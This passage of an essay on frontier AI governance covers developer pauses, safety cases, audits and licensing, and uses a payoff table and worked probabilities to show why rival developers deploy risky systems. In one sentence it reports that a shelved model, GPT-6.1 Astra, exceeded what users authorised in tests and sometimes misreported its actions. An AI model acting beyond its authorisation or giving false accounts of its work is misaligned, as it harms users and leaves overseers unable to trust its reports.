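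OpenAI moved in the other direction after the July incident. In August it said it would keep its largest planned training run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment" (quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). In September it called for safety cases before frontier training continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from industries where failures can kill people. It nearly reverses the presumption of benefit, because the lack of such an argument counts against going ahead.

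*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from one stage to the next. The weak point is again who judges the safety cases, because a developer that approves its own may overlook a flaw it also missed when writing it.

Such internal rules can still stop a product. In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model went beyond what users had authorised and sometimes misreported what it had done. These faults are worrying in an agent, but OpenAI shelved the model because it failed to meet a standard, without anyone having to prove that the faults would cause a disaster.

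Legislators have begun to add outside checks. An Illinois law requires independent audits of large AI developers, which makes it harder for them to ignore their own safety rules. An audit is a weaker check than the approval a new medicine needs, because the developer doesn't have to persuade a regulator before training or releasing a model. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal law has the same limit. A government body would have to evaluate the most capable models but could not block them, according to TheZvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

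In September, OpenAI went further and called for mandatory national safety requirements, but it still didn't want international standards to create licensing automatically. Amodei's November proposal would give officials more power. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, it would let public agencies or licensed third parties test models and block their training or deployment. Developers of the most capable models would then have a burden of proof much closer to a drug company's.

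### If rivals deploy anyway

Developers often object that restraint is pointless because a less careful rival will deploy the same technology. The strength of this objection depends on how the risks combine. Suppose five companies each run a system with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.9%. If one company holds back, it falls to 3.9%, so that company's restraint removes about a fifth of the risk even though the other four go ahead.

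The objection is stronger when a release by any one company is enough to make something available, such as weights with a dangerous ability. If each of four rivals has an independent 50% chance of publishing equivalent weights, there is only a 6% chance that none of them will, so one developer's restraint rarely prevents the release. Restraint may still delay the release, which gives people time to repair weak systems. This could matter soon, since OpenAI expects open models to reach abilities comparable to those of its July agents.

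Holding back could even make things worse. If the first company to deploy wins the whole market, a careful company with a 1% risk might, by waiting, lose it to a reckless one with a 3% risk. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it dropped its pledge, saying that if only the careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. This reasoning is valid if the careful company really is safer and can reduce the danger by leading the race, but every company has an incentive to believe both things about itself.

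Developers can coordinate to avoid deployments that would leave them all worse off. Suppose two developers each gain 10 units by deploying a risky system, and each deployment imposes an expected loss of 6 units on each of them. The table shows the result for one developer.

| | The other holds back | The other deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −6 |
| Deploy | 4 | −2 |

Deploying is better for each developer whatever the other does, so both deploy and each loses 2. If both held back, neither would lose anything. A penalty for deploying changes the result if its expected size exceeds 4. A fine of 5 works only if regulators catch more than 80% of violations, and a fine of 20 works if they catch more than 20%.

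Recent behaviour fits this pattern. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by AiNews, allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. OpenAI proposed that developers agree on capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one.

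As Diario TI points out, the proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures. Without inspection or a penalty, the agreement wouldn't change the incentives in the table.

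The same problem affects individual pauses. Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the work begin, but the post also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in a filing to investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. Developers could make such statements more useful to one another by letting inspectors check when large training runs start and stop.

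If coordination fails, a developer may have a good reason to deploy a technology that it would rather nobody had. In the table, each developer does better by deploying, even though both end up worse off than if neither had deployed. The fact that rivals will deploy a technology therefore doesn't show that it is beneficial.
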